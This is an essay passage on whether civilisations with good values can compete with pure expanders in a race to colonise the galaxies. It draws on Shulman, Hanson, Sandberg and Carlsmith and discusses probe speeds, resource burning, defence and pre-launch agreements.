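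Tomasik's better suggestion is for ecologists and welfarists to live in every galaxy in the same proportions, rather than divide the universe by place, so that each side can watch the other locally. He also suggests resolving everything before the first probes leave, perhaps by loading every probe with the same compromise. That would stop either side from taking more than its share of galaxies, but it would work only if the probes' descendants kept their goals for billions of years, which he thinks would be very hard to ensure.

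### Happy lives against pure expansion

A civilisation has to reach a distant galaxy before it can make happy minds, paperclips or nature reserves there. On his blog, Reflective Disequilibrium, Carl Shulman asked in 2012 how a civilisation that wants good lives would fare in a race for the galaxies. He imagined the Eudaimonians, who turn star systems into homes for large numbers of happy people, competing with the Locusts, who set out from nearby at the same time and want only to expand as fast as possible.

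Shulman argues that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive as the Locusts, because they can postpone creating good lives until their probes have reached the most distant galaxies. Until then, their probes race outwards like the Locusts', carrying in addition only instructions for what to do at the end. Shulman guesses that these might slow a probe by one part in a trillion. When the Locusts had travelled 10 billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, far less than the differences chance would produce.

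How much a lead in speed matters depends on how far apart the two sides start. Suppose their homes are g light years apart and the Locusts are faster by a fraction e. The Eudaimonians arrive first out to a distance of g/e in the direction directly away from the Locusts, so they get a ball of space roughly that wide, or as much of it as lies within the 16.5 billion light years anyone can reach. The table assumes a starting distance of 10 light years.

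| Locusts' lead in speed | Width of the ball (light years) | Eudaimonians' share of reachable galaxies |
|---|---|---|
| One part in a trillion | 10 trillion | 49.9% |
| One part in 10 billion | 100 billion | 44% |
| One part in a billion | 10 billion | 3% |
| One part in a million | 10 million | Almost none |
| 1% | 1,000 | Part of one galaxy |

Shulman's conclusion holds if the lead is a trillionth, but a lead of a billionth would ruin the Eudaimonians. If the two homes were 100,000 light years apart, about the width of the Milky Way, the Eudaimonians could tolerate a lead 10,000 times as large. The limit on how far anyone can travel also protects them. Shulman notes that in an endless universe, even the slightest lead would eventually let the faster probes surround the slower ones and take nearly everything beyond them.

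### The cost of going faster

The Locusts might gain a much larger lead by using up each galaxy they reach to get to the next one sooner. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises this possibility in his 2025 talk *Can goodness compete?*, with an imagined gain of 1%. He is replying to Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, that agents with good values can copy whatever their competitors do and so have no built-in disadvantage. Someone who wants happy minds can copy a paperclip-maker, since both want resources left over at the end, but a Locust doesn't need any left over.

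Shulman answers that the Eudaimonians would burn galaxies too, as long as the extra speed gained them more than they burned. They would stop towards the end, when few unclaimed galaxies remained. Seven-eighths of the reachable volume is in the outer half of the distance, so they could burn every galaxy in the inner half and still have most of what they reached. They would lose some of the rest to Locusts who kept burning.

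*Burning the Cosmic Commons* (Hanson 1998) gives a reason to expect colonies everywhere to keep burning resources. Suppose one in 100 probes survives to found a new colony. A colony that launches 1,000 probes has ten successors. A rival that launches earlier, when it can send only 100, has one successor, but that one is farther ahead. As long as colonies at the front average more than one surviving successor, some can give up successors for speed. The process stops only when the average falls to one, and by then everything that could have gone into other aims has gone into staying in front.

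Hanson compares the result to a wildfire that burns the kindling and leaves most of the slow-burning tree trunks. Colonists at the front use whatever supports rapid growth and leave the rest, so a patient value system might still find plenty to use behind them. He assumes short hops between many colonies, with enough variety among the colonists for the fastest to win out over many generations. Sandberg (2018), in *Space races*, objects that a civilisation could launch probes directly at distant galaxies, which would leave few generations for selection to act on. Shulman expects error-correcting codes to keep a probe's goals from changing.

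In a comment on Shulman's post, Hanson agreed that patient colonists could keep a large part of the universe if they started with a large part of the frontier and raced as hard as everyone else until they had fallen too far behind, but he thought this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that programming self-control into a probe is a different problem from finding a person who has it. In *The Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (Hanson 2008), a few colonists who give up the race and stay put can end up populating the whole region behind the front, and competition selects against them only weakly. This puts Hanson's view much closer to Shulman's than the wildfire comparison suggests.

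Physics determines whether burning galaxies would let probes travel faster. Sandberg calculates that the matter of one solar system, perfectly converted, could send thousands of tonnes of probes towards every reachable star at about 96% of the speed of light. A side could still gain much by going faster, because a rise from 99% to 99.9% of the speed of light is an increase of nearly 1%, and the table shows the effect of an increase that size. The Eudaimonians are safe only if something limits both sides to the same speed. Dust and radiation might do so, since they destroy probes that go too fast, but a side willing to spend resources on heavier shielding could raise its limit.

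The race also gives people who want only distant galaxies a use for nearby matter. In one of Sandberg's examples, a group with 80% of a solar system's resources heads straight for a target 200 light years away and arrives in 240 years. A poorer group would take 361 years to get there directly, but only 214 if it first gathered resources from the stars around it. The richer group could do the same and win. A community that wanted to keep the Sun's neighbourhood as it is would therefore be in conflict with groups that wanted to use its matter as fuel.

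### Holding a galaxy

Shulman's argument also depends on the Eudaimonians keeping the resources they reach. A reader pointed out that if defence is difficult, they might have to spend all their resources on it. Shulman answered that the distances are very large, and that if the Eudaimonians felt unsafe, they could at least use their resources quickly. They would then have to give up any plan to wait trillions of years for a colder universe.

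Hanson's 1998 model ignores differences in the resources needed for defence and assumes that whoever lands first keeps the place. In his 2008 chapter, he assumes that invading even a moderately developed colony would use more resources than it gained, but that weapons that could destroy one from far away might require few resources. *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, an essay by a writer who warns that he is not a physicist, also favours the defender. According to a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), invaders must carry fuel all the way to slow down on arrival. By Sandberg's formula, a ship travelling at 87% of the speed of light must set out with 3.7 times the mass it delivers if it has a perfect engine, and more than 60,000 times if it brakes by nuclear fusion.

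Sandberg adds that defenders could destroy their own resources rather than surrender them, leaving the invader with a loss, but he says this deters only invaders who want the resources. It wouldn't deter the welfarists, who might welcome the ecologists' destruction of a galaxy full of wildlife. A border that would hold between groups indifferent to each other's values can therefore be unsafe between groups whose values are opposed.

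Others are less confident about defence. *Colder Wars* argues that the threat of retaliation won't keep the peace in space and that pre-emptive strikes are almost guaranteed. Carlsmith is surprised at how sure people are that defenders would have the advantage. If defenders don't have it, he expects arms races with Locusts, who would be happy to build weapons. A commenter on his talk puts the chance that defence wins at perhaps 80%, and so expects unrestrained Locusts to destroy about a fifth of the future's value. The same commenter mentions vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. If anyone could trigger it, a group with very few resources could threaten every other region, however the galaxies were divided.

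### Agreements before the launch

Carlsmith separates races that everyone would like to call off from races against Locusts. If two sides burn galaxies only because they fear losing to each other, both would gain by slowing down, and he is fairly optimistic that better technology will help them make binding agreements. A Locust has no reason to join such an agreement, though Shulman's version, which burns resources only for speed, might in principle trade a galaxy far behind the frontier for fuel near it. A Locust that values consumption for its own sake would want both the galaxy and the fuel.

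Shulman's argument doesn't need any agreement with the Locusts. Hanson's 1998 model rules out agreements because it is hard to see who could enforce a claim to a galaxy nobody has reached yet. On a mailing list that March, Hanson wrote that the cost of catching colonists who slip ahead grows roughly exponentially with their lead. His later chapter leaves a short period in which enforcement could work, while the economy near Earth is still growing fast and richer, more advanced ships can overtake anyone who leaves early. Once that growth slows and enough varied colonists are on their way, nobody behind them can punish or reward them.

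People who want to prevent a race with Locusts therefore have to act before it starts. Carlsmith says this might involve, for example, bans on creating agents with Locust-like values and limits on settling space, reproduction or military power. He thinks the best futures would probably need a good deal of this, but he finds it frightening because whoever had the power to impose these restrictions could also use it for tyranny or to hold back all change.

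### Which conflicts are over resources

The ecologists and the welfarists would still be in conflict if matter were unlimited, so their conflict is not over resources, even if they use galaxies to fight it or trade them for concessions. The Eudaimonians and the Locusts do compete for resources, because the Eudaimonians can't create happy lives in a galaxy that the Locusts burn. Any two value systems that race for unclaimed galaxies also compete for resources, whatever they plan to build there.

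Weapons are different when two sides gather them only out of fear, as Bostrom's home-planet agent does, because trust would remove the need for them.

The two kinds of conflict can also occur together. Shulman allows that the Locusts' way of life might contain more misery than happiness, and one of his readers worried that the probes might suffer. In either case, the Eudaimonians would have reason to object to the Locusts' half of the universe even if their own half were safe.
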